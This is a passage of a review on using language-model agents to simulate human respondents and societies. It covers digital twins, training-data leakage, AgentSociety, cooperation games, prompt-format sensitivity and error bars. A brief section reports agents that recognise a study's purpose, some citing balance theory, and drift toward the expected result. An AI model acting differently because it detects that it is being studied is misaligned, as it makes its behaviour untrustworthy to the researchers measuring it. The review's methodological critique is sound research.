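| Agents with 70% of the variation | 9.1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Among the real employees, the first 2.7 percent to delegate lead others to join, raising the total to 4.3 percent, then 5.6, and so on until everyone delegates. The twins start at 1.4 percent, reach 1.8 and then 2.0, and stop soon afterward because too few of them have thresholds that low. The researcher would therefore wrongly report that almost nobody will delegate.

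The example uses a population close to a tipping point, and with other thresholds the lost variation might make no difference. It also assumes that everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in people's decisions can start a spread that would otherwise stall, because it has much the same effect as more varied thresholds. Twins may also lack this randomness. If the language model always gives the most likely answer, a twin will make the same choice every time, while real people change about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks.

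Some aggregate outcomes can emerge even when agents vary little. Schelling gave all his agents the same preferred share of similar neighbors, and the board still became segregated. Wu and colleagues mention a version with language-model agents that also produced segregation. They recommend that researchers report variation along with averages and, when variation is too low, limit their claims to qualitative patterns in the population as a whole.

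### Testing on events that are already in the training data

Leakage occurs when information about the correct answer gets into a model before the test. The training data for a 2024 language model probably includes many accounts of the 2021 elections. If a researcher has the model imitate voters from that year, the vote totals may be right because the result is in the training data, even if the model is poor at imitating voters.

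The study by Neruda and colleagues shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. They used ten facts about each of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, such as age, education, district and income, to write a short description of each person in Czech, ending with the words "I voted for". Four OpenAI models estimated how likely the person was to have voted in the 2021 parliamentary election and, if so, how likely they were to have chosen each party. Someone with a 60 percent chance of voting and a 50 percent chance of choosing a given party added 0.3 of a vote to that party's total. The totals came close to the official result, but the training data of all four models extended to at least October 2023, two years after the election.

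As a sensible precaution, Neruda and colleagues also had the models give the election result directly, without any description of a voter, to measure how much the models could produce from memory. They present the work as a study of what language models have absorbed about society and do not claim to have predicted the election.

Hiding an event's name and date is not a reliable solution, because a model may infer them from the other details, as Wu and colleagues warn. Testing on events that happened after the training data ends is better, which is why the unpublished experiments in the study by Hewitt and colleagues matter so much. Even then, a researcher who knows the outcome can, consciously or not, try several sets of instructions until one gives the right answer.

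Registering a forecast before the event removes both problems. The researcher chooses the model, instructions and simulated population, runs the simulation, and deposits the forecast in a dated public archive. No training text can contain the outcome, and nobody can adjust the simulation to fit it. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports a test in which the predictions were made months before any of the people answered. The drawback is that a forecast of how delegation will affect employment over five years takes five years to check.

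Leakage can also occur within a single person's data. If an interview includes a question that later appears in the test, the twin only has to repeat the person's answer. Park and colleagues identified the 27 questions they removed by comparing all 54,694 possible pairs of interview and survey questions.

### Simile, Aaru and the 2024 election

Companies already sell simulated people to clients who want to predict how customers or voters will react. Park and two other researchers on his study cofounded one of these companies, Simile. Robb Willer, who worked on that study and the one by Hewitt and colleagues, owns shares in it. Park and colleagues disclose these interests and say that they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and that nobody may use the interviews commercially. Peng and colleagues report that Simile recently raised $100 million, and cite a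 December 2025 report valuing another company, Aaru, at $1 billion.

Aaru simulated voters before the 2024 US presidential election and forecast that Kamala Harris would win, but Donald Trump did. The error is weak evidence against the method, since the race was close and many conventional polls also favored Harris. A correct forecast would have been equally weak evidence for the method, because a coin toss would have had an even chance of naming the winner. Forecasting vote shares for many elections, and publishing every forecast whether or not it proved accurate, would be much more informative.

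Predicting an election is also different from measuring opinion. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is skeptical of simulated respondents but accepts that predicting an election result does not require talking to voters. The votes will be counted, and any model that predicts the count well is good enough. What people currently think about a new policy is much harder to determine, and there may never be a count to check it against.

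In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey researchers Morris, Leff and Enns tested several approaches popular in the industry. Like the other Verasight report, theirs comes from a company that competes with simulated surveys. Their twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and live news did not help. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

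In a random sample of real people, the same increase would reduce the margin of error from about 4.4 to 1.4 points, because each new person adds independent information. Five thousand twins that run on the same language model share its mistakes, so a client can buy a very large simulated sample and be no better informed about a new question, such as whether nurses would accept an AI that sets their shifts.

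## Simulated communities of language-model agents

Digital twins usually answer alone, so they cannot show how people affect each other's choices. To simulate this, researchers let language-model agents talk to one another and react to what the others do. Mistakes can then spread, because one agent's unrealistic action becomes part of the situation that the others respond to. A simulated community can therefore be unrealistic even if each agent answers well on its own.

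### From a town of 25 agents to a city of 10,000

The best-known early community is Smallville, a town of 25 agents that resembles the computer game The Sims. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, wrote one paragraph about each agent's job and relationships and let ChatGPT decide what the agent did. (Joon Sung Park later led the study of 1,052 digital twins.) The language models of the time could not read an agent's whole life story before every decision, so the program had three parts to manage it:

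- *Memory.* The program records everything the agent does or notices in plain English. Before each decision, it retrieves the entries that are most recent, important and relevant.
- *Reflection.* The language model draws general conclusions from these entries and adds them to the record. An agent that has often seen a neighbor with library books might conclude that the neighbor is studying.
- *Planning.* The model writes a plan for the day, breaks it into smaller steps, and changes it when something unexpected happens.

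A user gave one agent the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days of game time, the agents spread the invitations, one asked another to be their date, and guests arrived at the right time. In an ordinary game, a programmer would have had to script all of this.

Park and colleagues wanted characters that seem alive, so they tested whether the agents were believable by interviewing them about their memories and plans. All three parts of the program made the answers more believable. The most common faults were forgetting relevant events, embellishing memories and speaking too formally. The party shows that news can spread among such agents without a script, but not whether it would spread as fast or as far among 25 real neighbors.

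Piao, Yan and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing built a much larger community in *AgentSociety* (2025). It can hold more than 10,000 agents, who live in a city with a map, an economy and a social network. Each agent has a fixed profile and a changing state, which includes six emotions and its attitudes to various topics, all on scales from 0 to 10. Its needs range from food and rest to company and personal growth, and the most urgent one determines what it does next.

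Language models make only some of the decisions. If an agent wants company, the model may decide that it should go to a café and how far it is willing to travel. A formula then gives the probability that an agent at place i chooses café j:

P(i,j) = (S(j) / D(i,j)^β) / Σ (S(k) / D(i,k)^β)

Here S is a café's attractiveness, D is its distance, β sets how strongly distance puts people off, and the sum runs over every café k within range. If β is 2, an agent choosing between two equally attractive cafés, one twice as far away as the other, picks the nearer one 80 percent of the time.

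In the economy, agents decide how much to work and spend, which determines their hours, income and monthly budget. In the social network, they have relatives, friends and colleagues, and mostly communicate by text message. They cannot change jobs, borrow or invest, which Piao and colleagues leave for future work. The simulation therefore cannot be used to study many questions about delegation, since a bookkeeper in this city who lost work to AI could not move to another occupation.

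The agents are also less social than the number of interactions suggests. Piao and colleagues report 5 million interactions, or about 492 per agent on a typical day. About 466 of these are requests for information about the city, and only nine are messages to other agents.

### AgentSociety and real events

Piao and colleagues ran five social experiments in AgentSociety and argue that the results match those of real-world experiments. The table shows what they compared and how close the results were.

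| Case | Result in the simulation | Real-world comparison | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | The share of agents who travel falls from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovers | Daily trips in Columbia, South Carolina | Similar curve over nine days, with gaps at the height of the storm; no error figure |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Spending rises and depression falls | A trial in Texas | Same direction; no comparison of size |
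| Inflammatory messages | They spread further than neutral ones; suspending accounts works better than cutting links | Earlier research on how such messages spread | General agreement on the spread; no test of the remedies |
| Low-carbon travel | All six campaigns cut emissions; appeals to personal duty work best | Earlier research on environmental norms | General agreement; no real campaign |
| Gun control debate | 52% of agents become more extreme if they hear only their own side, against 39% in ordinary discussion | The idea of echo chambers | No data on people |

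Only the hurricane case compares the simulation with real data day by day. The test is not very demanding, because the agents received weather updates and any language model's training text will include the fact that people stay at home in a hurricane. Training text from after 2019 may also include reports of this particular storm. Emergency planners need to know how many people stay at home and for how long, and an error figure would have helped to answer that.

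The basic income test is even weaker. Its agreement with the Texas results provides very little evidence that the simulation is realistic, though Piao and colleagues treat it as validation. Almost any spending rule would make people spend more when they receive an extra $1,000 a month, and a simulated effect ten times too large would still have the right direction.

More worryingly, when agents in the gun control case heard only arguments from the other side, 89 percent became more moderate and the remaining 11 percent switched sides. None ignored the arguments or became more stubborn, though at least some real people would. Agents this agreeable might also accept an employer's case for delegation too easily.

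### What critics and defenders say

Weak tests of this kind are common in the field. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) systematically reviewed studies that put language models into agent-based models. They found that researchers often judge a simulation by whether it looks right, or by an outcome only loosely connected to the mechanism they want to explain. The party in Smallville is an example of the first, and the basic income test comes close to the second.

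Agent-based models had problems with validation long before language models. Researchers often chose the agents' rules by intuition, and others could hardly ever replicate their results. Some published findings turned out to be software bugs. Critics also complained that the agents were too simple to represent people. Language models seem to solve this last problem, since their agents can remember, argue and tell stories. But Larooij and Törnberg give three reasons why they may make validation harder:

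- *Nobody can read the rule, and its results vary.* The same instructions can lead to different actions in different runs, which makes a simulation harder to reproduce.
- *The agents may not resemble the people they represent.* They tend to be too polite and too wordy, and they often act out stereotypes. They may also reproduce a finding from the scientific literature in their training text, which researchers could mistake for something that emerged from the simulation.
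- *Behavior can become erratic in unfamiliar situations.* Language models have no internal way of checking whether their output is correct, and they are less reliable when a situation differs from those in their training data.

The third problem matters most for delegation, since researchers want to use the simulation precisely because the situation is new.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that conversation is only part of a society. Rules, prices and the ranking of posts also affect what people do. If a simulation contains only conversation, a researcher can study a new rule only by describing it to the agents in words. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI and cuts the time nurses have for each patient. In a simulation without a clock or a patient list, the researcher can only tell the agents they are busy and hope they act accordingly.

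Defenders reply that simulations can be useful without making accurate forecasts. Zhang and colleagues distinguish simulations that reproduce known behavior from what they call "proactive exploration", which examines what might follow from conditions nobody has observed, such as an untested policy. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) describes its simulation as a way to produce hypotheses and try out ideas quickly. Experiments with people are slow and expensive and sometimes do harm, so it helps to find the most promising ideas first.

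This argument is good when an experiment with people will follow, because a bad suggestion from the simulation then leads to only one disappointing experiment. It is less convincing for the structural effects of delegation, because no experiment on a whole society will follow. Even for choosing ideas, the simulation has to do better than the researcher's own judgment, and only a comparison with real results can show whether it does.

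### The same games with people and with language models

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment on cooperation with language models in place of the human players. The game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player has several neighbors and chooses each round whether to cooperate with all of them or defect. Two neighbors who cooperate earn 7 points each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the defector gets 10. If both defect, neither gets anything.

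There were 625 players in a regular grid, with about 4 neighbors each, and 604 in an irregular network, with 2 to 16 neighbors each. The researchers also ran versions in which players got new neighbors every round. The instructions called the two choices green and brown so that the language models would be less likely to recognize the game.

Nine language models produced very different levels of cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a version of Llama 4 for the main tests because its results on the grid were closest to the human ones. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players cooperated and its standard deviation across players.

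| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, standard deviation | Llama 4, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8 | 29.1 | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Irregular | 40.5 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbors each round | 29.2 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Irregular, new neighbors each round | 32.2 | 36.1 | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The language model matched the general course of the game well. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then leveled off, as it did among people. The shape of the network made little difference, as in the human experiment, although theory had predicted more cooperation in the irregular network. The model's averages differed from the human averages by 4 to 9 percentage points. The researchers chose the model for its fit on the grid, so the agreement there is partly a result of calibration.

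The individual players were much less realistic. In three of the four versions they varied far too little, as digital twins do. In the irregular network the standard deviation was about right, but the overall distribution was not. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared it with a population in which everyone cooperates at random with the same probability. Matching the human distribution would have required changing each random player's cooperation rate by an average of 7.4 points, and each Llama player's by an average of 9.1 points.

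The agents also followed different rules from people. A person's probability of cooperating depended on whether that person had just cooperated and on how many neighbors had. On the grid, Llama 4's probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After it had defected, more cooperation among its neighbors changed its behavior in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the 40-point gap to about 26 points but did not correct the reversed response to neighbors.

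A broader benchmark found that the agreement between models and people can disappear as a game goes on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 language models with published results from people in five kinds of game, and for most of the comparisons set in advance how close a result had to be. In one game, four players receive 20 points per round and can put some of them into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group receives 1.6 points in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and about 15 percent by the tenth round.

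In the first round, 8 of the 11 models with enough data were within 10 percentage points of the human figure, but none were in the last round. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. Contributions from simple agents with a hand-written rule to give more when others do fell from 48 to 7 percent. The rule had an advantage because it comes from experiments on people in this kind of game, but the result shows that a well-researched rule can be more realistic than a language model.

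Bin Tareaf also tested fines in the same game, letting players pay to take points away from those who contributed little. This option usually raises contributions among people. With language models, contributions in the last round fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percent of the players' points. A researcher who used one of these four models to study fines would have concluded that fines reduce contributions.

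The benchmark grades findings as exploratory, robust or transferable to people. The only robust finding was that a group of agents tends to settle on a shared name for something. The others were exploratory, and no finding was transferable.

Bin Tareaf used models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026. More capable models might do better, but the digital twins of real Americans did not become more accurate in economic games when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-4o.

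### Why a correct total can mislead

A simulation can get the total right while misrepresenting the individuals. In an invented example, a bank has 100 loan officers who use an AI. Forty always check its recommendations, 20 check if it takes less than five minutes, and 40 never check. In the simulation, every agent checks a random 60 percent of its files. The total is 60 percent in both cases, and the simulation will get it right every month as long as nothing changes.

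Then the AI's reports become longer, and checking them takes ten minutes. The 20 officers in the middle group stop checking, so the real total falls to 40 percent, while the simulation still predicts 60 percent. Records of individual officers would have revealed the problem, because real officers check either everything or nothing, while the simulated ones are all alike. More data on past totals would not have revealed it. But even the individual records could not identify the 20 officers who were about to stop. To identify them, the bank would have to observe its officers when checking takes different amounts of time.

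Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A match between totals is useful evidence if researchers only want to forecast a total under conditions close to the original experiment, but predicting how people will respond to new incentives also requires getting the individual differences and decision rules right. For example, if a program placed reliable cooperators on the grid, simulated players who had just defected would respond in the wrong direction.

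Bin Tareaf tested what happens when the incentives change. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People offer about 40 points on average. Only one of the 12 models, Qwen2.5-14B, matched this figure.

Bin Tareaf then changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, which made rejecting any lower offer the better choice. Qwen2.5-14B, the model that had looked most human in the familiar game, had rejected offers of up to 33 points there. Under the new rules it should have rejected more offers, but it rejected only offers of 10 and accepted 20 points when it could have had 40.

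Only one model adjusted correctly, and it was the only one tested that had been specially trained in reasoning. Another, Qwen3-32B, began to reject offers of up to 30 points, which is close to what people reject in the ordinary game. It may have been reproducing accounts of the game in its training data. The test compares the models' choices with the ones that would earn the most, not with people's choices. People do not always maximize their earnings either, but few would take 20 points instead of 40 for no reason.

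Accurate predictions of individuals do not guarantee an accurate forecast of the group. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) used simpler statistical models to predict opinions in communities of language-model agents. Adding information about neighbors' opinions improved predictions for individual agents in all 16 settings, but it did not always improve forecasts of the group. In a forecast over several rounds, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors can build up. Researchers therefore need to test accuracy for individuals and for the group separately.

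### News in a simulated social media feed

In their feed study, Li and colleagues compared the simulated effect of an intervention with one from a field experiment. They wanted to find out how a social media platform could get people to pay more attention to reliable news. They created 15,000 agents, each with an age, gender and education, and had GPT-4o-mini play all of them. In each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers excluded agents that never reacted to anything, leaving 13,835.

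| Change to the feed | News reactions per agent and step | News as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two news posts added under a celebrity's name | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added near the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

After running the simulation, Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news posts with the result of an earlier field experiment on YouTube. In that experiment, Yu and colleagues raised the share of news in people's recommendations by 12.0 percentage points, and the share of news in what they watched rose by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points for each point added. The corresponding increase in the simulation was 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

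The test was easy to pass, so the apparent closeness of these figures is weak evidence for the simulation. If agents without any psychology reacted to posts at random, the share of news in their reactions would rise by one point for each extra point in the feed, a score of 1.0. The version with four added posts is the fairer comparison, because its 9.9-point increase in news is closest to the increase on YouTube. Its effect was about 18 percent too small. Li and colleagues acknowledge that watching a video is different from liking a post, and they treat the comparison as initial evidence.

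No field experiment supports the study's most striking result, that moving news to the top of the feed works more than four times as well as adding twice as many posts. Real people also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but the agents may exaggerate this effect because the language model receives all 40 posts at once instead of scrolling, and language models tend to give too much weight to certain positions in a long text. In the unchanged feed, 70 percent of all reactions went to the first three posts, whether or not they were news. Li and colleagues warn against relying on the size of this effect.

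No comparable experiment supports the celebrity result either. A platform could use the simulation to decide that both ideas are worth testing, but not to estimate how much more news its users would read. Li and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which researchers generate the simulated predictions before running the experiment on people.

### From a small group to a large population

Most of these simulations have far fewer agents than the societies they represent. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, studied which social mechanisms still work when a population grows. Leaving aside interactions between different channels, they express the effect of a mechanism in a population of N agents as

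E(N) = Σ q(N) · Δ(N)

For each channel through which the mechanism works, q is the share of decisions the channel reaches and Δ is the change in behavior when it reaches them. The sum runs over all channels.

Gossip can have a much larger average effect in a small group than in a large one, even when agents respond to it in the same way. In one simulation with hand-written rules, an agent that had been treated badly told four others chosen at random. Agents had useful gossip for 75 percent of their decisions in a population of 10, but for only 1.3 percent in a population of 1,000. If hearing gossip about someone makes an agent 60 percentage points less likely to share with that person, the average effect is 45 points in the small population and less than one point in the large one.

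The population size at which gossip stops working is proportional to the number of people who hear each report multiplied by how long they remember it. A public record solves this problem because everyone can look up how an agent has behaved. With a public record, this information reached about 93 percent of decisions at every population size.

Wu and Xiao found the same pattern with language-model agents. In a group of eight, one badly behaved agent led to ten refusals to share. In a group of 64, gossip had 945 opportunities to affect a decision but never reached one.

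Agents who meet at random can reward each other's cooperation only if they meet again, and this stopped working as the population size increased from 20 to 40 agents. When agents always had the same neighbors, a stable minority cooperated in every population from 10 to 100,000. Language models were also affected by how information was worded. If a report gave only the number of complaints about someone, the stated population size had no detectable effect, but if it also gave the percentage, the agents took the size into account.

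Wu and Xiao made many of their predictions before running the simulations, and some were wrong. In one outside model, the breaking point was 2 to 2.5 times as high as they had predicted. Their method can help researchers choose which population sizes to simulate, but they did not test it on human groups, so it cannot give the size at which gossip would fail in a real town.

The results are a reason not to extrapolate from a small simulation of delegation to a large organization. In an office of eight, one employee who catches a serious mistake by an AI can warn everyone, and the others may start checking its work again. In a company of 10,000, the same warning will reach almost nobody unless the company has a newsletter or a public register of mistakes. A simulation of the office would therefore make the company look better at correcting itself than it is. Even a simulation of all 10,000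 employees would be inadequate if it left out a register that the real company has.

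## How results change with wording and design

A simulated office of eight can reasonably give a different result from a simulated company of 10,000, because in real life gossip reaches a larger share of a small group. But language-model agents may also behave differently when a researcher rewrites the same instructions as a list. If a result depends on such a choice, it may reflect the program more than the society it simulates.

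### One persona in three formats

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

The two players were copies of the same language model, and both were told to play the same persona, a character who wants to maximize its long-term payoff, studies its opponent for patterns to exploit, and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote the persona in three formats: two sentences of prose, four bullet points, and a small table. They ran each version 30 times.

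GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. The same change shifted cooperation among DeepSeek V3.2 agents by about 1 point. A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), compared runs with the same seed and corrected for the number of tests. Cooperation among GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98.2 percent with prose to 23.0 percent with bullets. The table gives the change from plain prose in percentage points.

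| Model | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The wording differs slightly between the three versions. The bullet list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the prose mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence. But the table has the same line and hardly affected GPT-5.2, so the extra emphasis cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern also differs between models, so a researcher who switches models has to repeat the test.

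Changing the description of the game had smaller effects. When the instructions spoke of cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 19 points more often than under the standard wording. In the other three models, the effect was either less than 3 points or not statistically significant. The GPT-5.2 result is inconsistent with the persona test, where agents with the prose persona cooperated 98.2 percent of the time, a rate too high to rise by 19 points. The framing test used the same persona but must have started from a lower rate, so something else in the setup apparently differed.

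The format of the game's history had the smallest effect. Presenting it as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed cooperation by at most 6 points in GPT-5.2 and made no significant difference in the other models.

### How interaction enlarges a small difference

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and one that copies its opponent's last move. Replacing prose with bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed a larger effect when agents played each other.

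An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent defects in 1 percent of rounds with one persona and 20 percent with another, until its partner defects, after which it always defects. Against a partner that always cooperates, the agent cooperates in 99 percent of rounds with the first persona and 80 percent with the second, a gap of 19 percentage points. When two agents with the same persona play each other for ten rounds, the first defection by either ends cooperation for both. They cooperate in about 91 percent of rounds with the first persona and 25 percent with the second, a gap of 66 points.

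Interaction between agents can also hide the effect of a persona's format. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table persona than with the prose persona. Defecting against that program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the agents must have defected almost never with the prose persona and almost always with the table persona. Yet two agents with the table persona cooperated with each other almost all the time. Testing agents one at a time would have identified the table as the riskiest format, even though the bullet list does far more damage when agents are paired.

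### Changing the network and changing the description

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation's design from changes to its representation. A design change alters the simulated world, such as who knows whom or how much the agents remember, while a representation change alters only how the program describes that world to the language model. A result that depends on the design may be a real finding, since a close-knit workplace may well respond to AI differently from a scattered one. A result that depends on the representation, such as whether the description uses bullet points, is much harder to defend.

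Their second simulation tests both. In it, 100 agents on a social network discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, about 30 percent of the agents look at recent posts by their direct contacts and then post, repost, reply or do nothing. Each agent's opinion is fixed, so the simulation can show whether agents form echo chambers, where they mostly interact with others who agree with them, but not whether opinions become more extreme.

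The main measure is assortativity, which is 0 if agents ignore opinion when choosing whom to interact with and 1 if they interact only with their own side. In the first study, four of the five design changes tested with GPT-5.2 gave these results:

- *More like-minded contacts.* Assortativity rose from 0.14 to 0.29 between the least and the most like-minded network. The share of interactions within the same group rose from 46 to 54 percent.
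- *Different agents in central positions.* This share was 76 percent when supporters of regulation had the most contacts and 69 percent when opponents did. Assortativity did not change significantly.
- *A longer feed.* Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277.
- *More active agents.* Making half of the agents active in each round had no significant effect.

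The follow-up contradicted the last two results. More activity raised assortativity in all four models, and a longer feed made no difference in GPT-5.2. Comparing runs with the same seed makes small effects easier to detect, which may explain the new result for activity but not why the effect of a longer feed shrank from 0.030 to 0.001. An audit's findings can therefore be fragile too, so one audit is not enough to establish which design choices are safe to ignore.

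The follow-up also rewrote the agents' profiles from bullet points into prose. In GPT-5.2, this lowered assortativity by 0.194. Changing whom the agents knew had a smaller effect, with assortativity differing by 0.145 between the least and the most like-minded network. The rewrite may have mattered because the bullet points gave each opinion as a number from −2 to 2, with a key, while the prose put it into words.

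GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 percent of cases under both formats, but the format changed whom they replied to or reposted. A researcher who counted only posts and replies would have concluded that the format made no difference.

### Matching the audit to the claim

Nobody can test every possible wording. Ye and colleagues therefore propose that the amount of testing should depend on what a researcher wants to claim, and they distinguish three levels:

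- *Exploration.* The simulation suggests a possibility, such as that nurses might stop checking an AI's work once their colleagues do. The researcher should show that the result does not come from a single wording, seed or model.
- *Mechanism.* The researcher claims to know why something happens, for example that nurses stop checking because they copy one another and not because they are short of time. This requires varying the agents' descriptions, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the way the outcome is measured.
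- *Policy.* The researcher claims that an intervention would work, such as a rule that a second nurse must check every tenth recommendation. This requires the most extensive audit, because someone may act on the result.

Simulations need more testing at every level when they are open-ended or the stakes are high. Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers decide before the runs what to vary and how much change the claim can tolerate. Afterward, researchers should classify the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate reliably is sensitive to implementation, and the claim that they form echo chambers is limited to networks with enough like-minded contacts.

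The scheme does not specify how many wordings or models are enough for a policy claim. The number of runs also rises quickly when variations are combined. Ye and colleagues varied the persona, the framing and the history one at a time. Running every combination of their three personas, three framings and four history formats 30 times in each of four models would take 4,320 games, and theirs is one of the simplest simulations in the field.

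### Agents that recognize the study

Instructions can also steer agents toward the expected result or reveal what the researcher hopes to find. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how common this is. For a version revised in September 2026, the team searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and used three language models to screen 2,575 records, which left 576 studies in 350 papers.

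One review of such simulations checked each study against six requirements. The agents should differ from one another, interact, and remember what happened. The instructions should not push them toward the expected result, and the agents should not be able to tell what the study is about. The researchers should also compare the outcome with data on real people, not only with a theory. Only 2.4 percent of the studies met all six requirements.

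Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could guess a study's purpose by showing its instructions to six recent language models. The models identified the purpose in 65.2 percent of cases, compared with 50.8 percent for older models in an earlier review of 39 papers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve, but the two reviews covered different studies. Models that recognize a study when asked about it also may not act on that knowledge during a run.

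The same six models judged that 50.6 percent of the instructions contained unnecessary steering. This figure is less certain, because GPT-5.6 flagged 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 only 27 percent, and the models agreed moderately with human judges on average. The models also tended to object to ordinary personality traits, which the human experts considered legitimate.

The best evidence that these flaws matter comes from five published simulations that Zhou and colleagues ran again.

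| Reported effect | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreads | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56 to 33 percent |
| Friendships become balanced, for example when two friends share an enemy | Had agents infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 61 to 34 percent |
| Messages stay accurate along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages became distorted much faster |
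| Agents follow the crowd | Replaced vote counts with a discussion | Agents followed the crowd less, and in some settings not at all |
| A few agents collect most of the friends | Replaced friend counts with conversations | The pattern remained |

Most of these effects became weaker and one survived, although Zhou and colleagues say that such effects often vanish or reverse. The message chain comes closest to a reversal. Once its agents no longer had to be accurate, their messages changed about as fast as those of agents told to be inaccurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

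In the friendship study, some agents cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory when deciding whom to like, so they had clearly recognized the experiment. Giving the agents varied profiles and hiding the study's purpose changed the results, but having them talk to each other made little difference on its own.

Removing an instruction does not necessarily make agents more realistic. Real people show confirmation bias, so agents told to have it may resemble them more closely. It is a mistake, however, to build in a tendency and then report it as a discovery. Zhou and colleagues accept programmed tendencies when they are part of the research question. A researcher may therefore assume that nurses trust AI too much and study what follows, but cannot use the same simulation as evidence that nurses trust AI too much.

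### Error bars for agents that talk to each other

Many simulated populations consist of copies of one language model. Researchers who treat each copy as an independent observation will get narrow error bars from a large population. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests whether copies remain independent after they talk to each other.

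In each run, eight copies of a Qwen model that differed only in a private briefing discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds. They answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Other copies got the same briefings but had no discussion. The answers of the copies that talked changed by 0.92 points more, summed over five personality traits, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. The result was almost the same for a second, unrelated budget.

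The paper's title attributes the loss of independence to social interaction, but much of the change also occurred without it. A third group of copies wrote about the budget on their own, with as many calls to the model as the groups that talked. Their answers changed by 1.45 points for the first budget, compared with 1.68 for copies that talked and 0.76 for copies that did neither. The difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant.

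For error bars, the important question is how similar the agents in one run become. Statisticians correct for this with a design factor:

D = 1 + (n − 1) · ρ

Here n is the number of agents in a run and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing n by D gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information. Zheng and colleagues' estimates of ρ ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, so some conditions showed no sign of dependence. At the highest value, D is about 1.9, so eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the correct error bars are nearly 40 percent wider than the usual calculation gives.

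The problem grows with the population. Suppose half of 1,000 simulated employees say they would let an AI approve their expenses. If all their answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. With a correlation of 0.129, the 1,000 answers provide as much information as eight independent ones, and the margin is about 35 points. The correlation would probably be much lower in a large company where most employees never talk, but even a correlation of 0.01 would widen the margin to about 10 points.

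Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each run as a single observation, however many agents it has, and comparing it with a run without interaction. Ye and colleagues already treat the run as the unit of analysis.

### Parameters that nobody has listed

Ye and colleagues accept that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices, but say that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with this. In rule-based models, the usual procedure is sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher varies the parameters over plausible ranges and records how the output changes. Fofanah did this with the elasticity of demand and the cost of AI in the labor market model.

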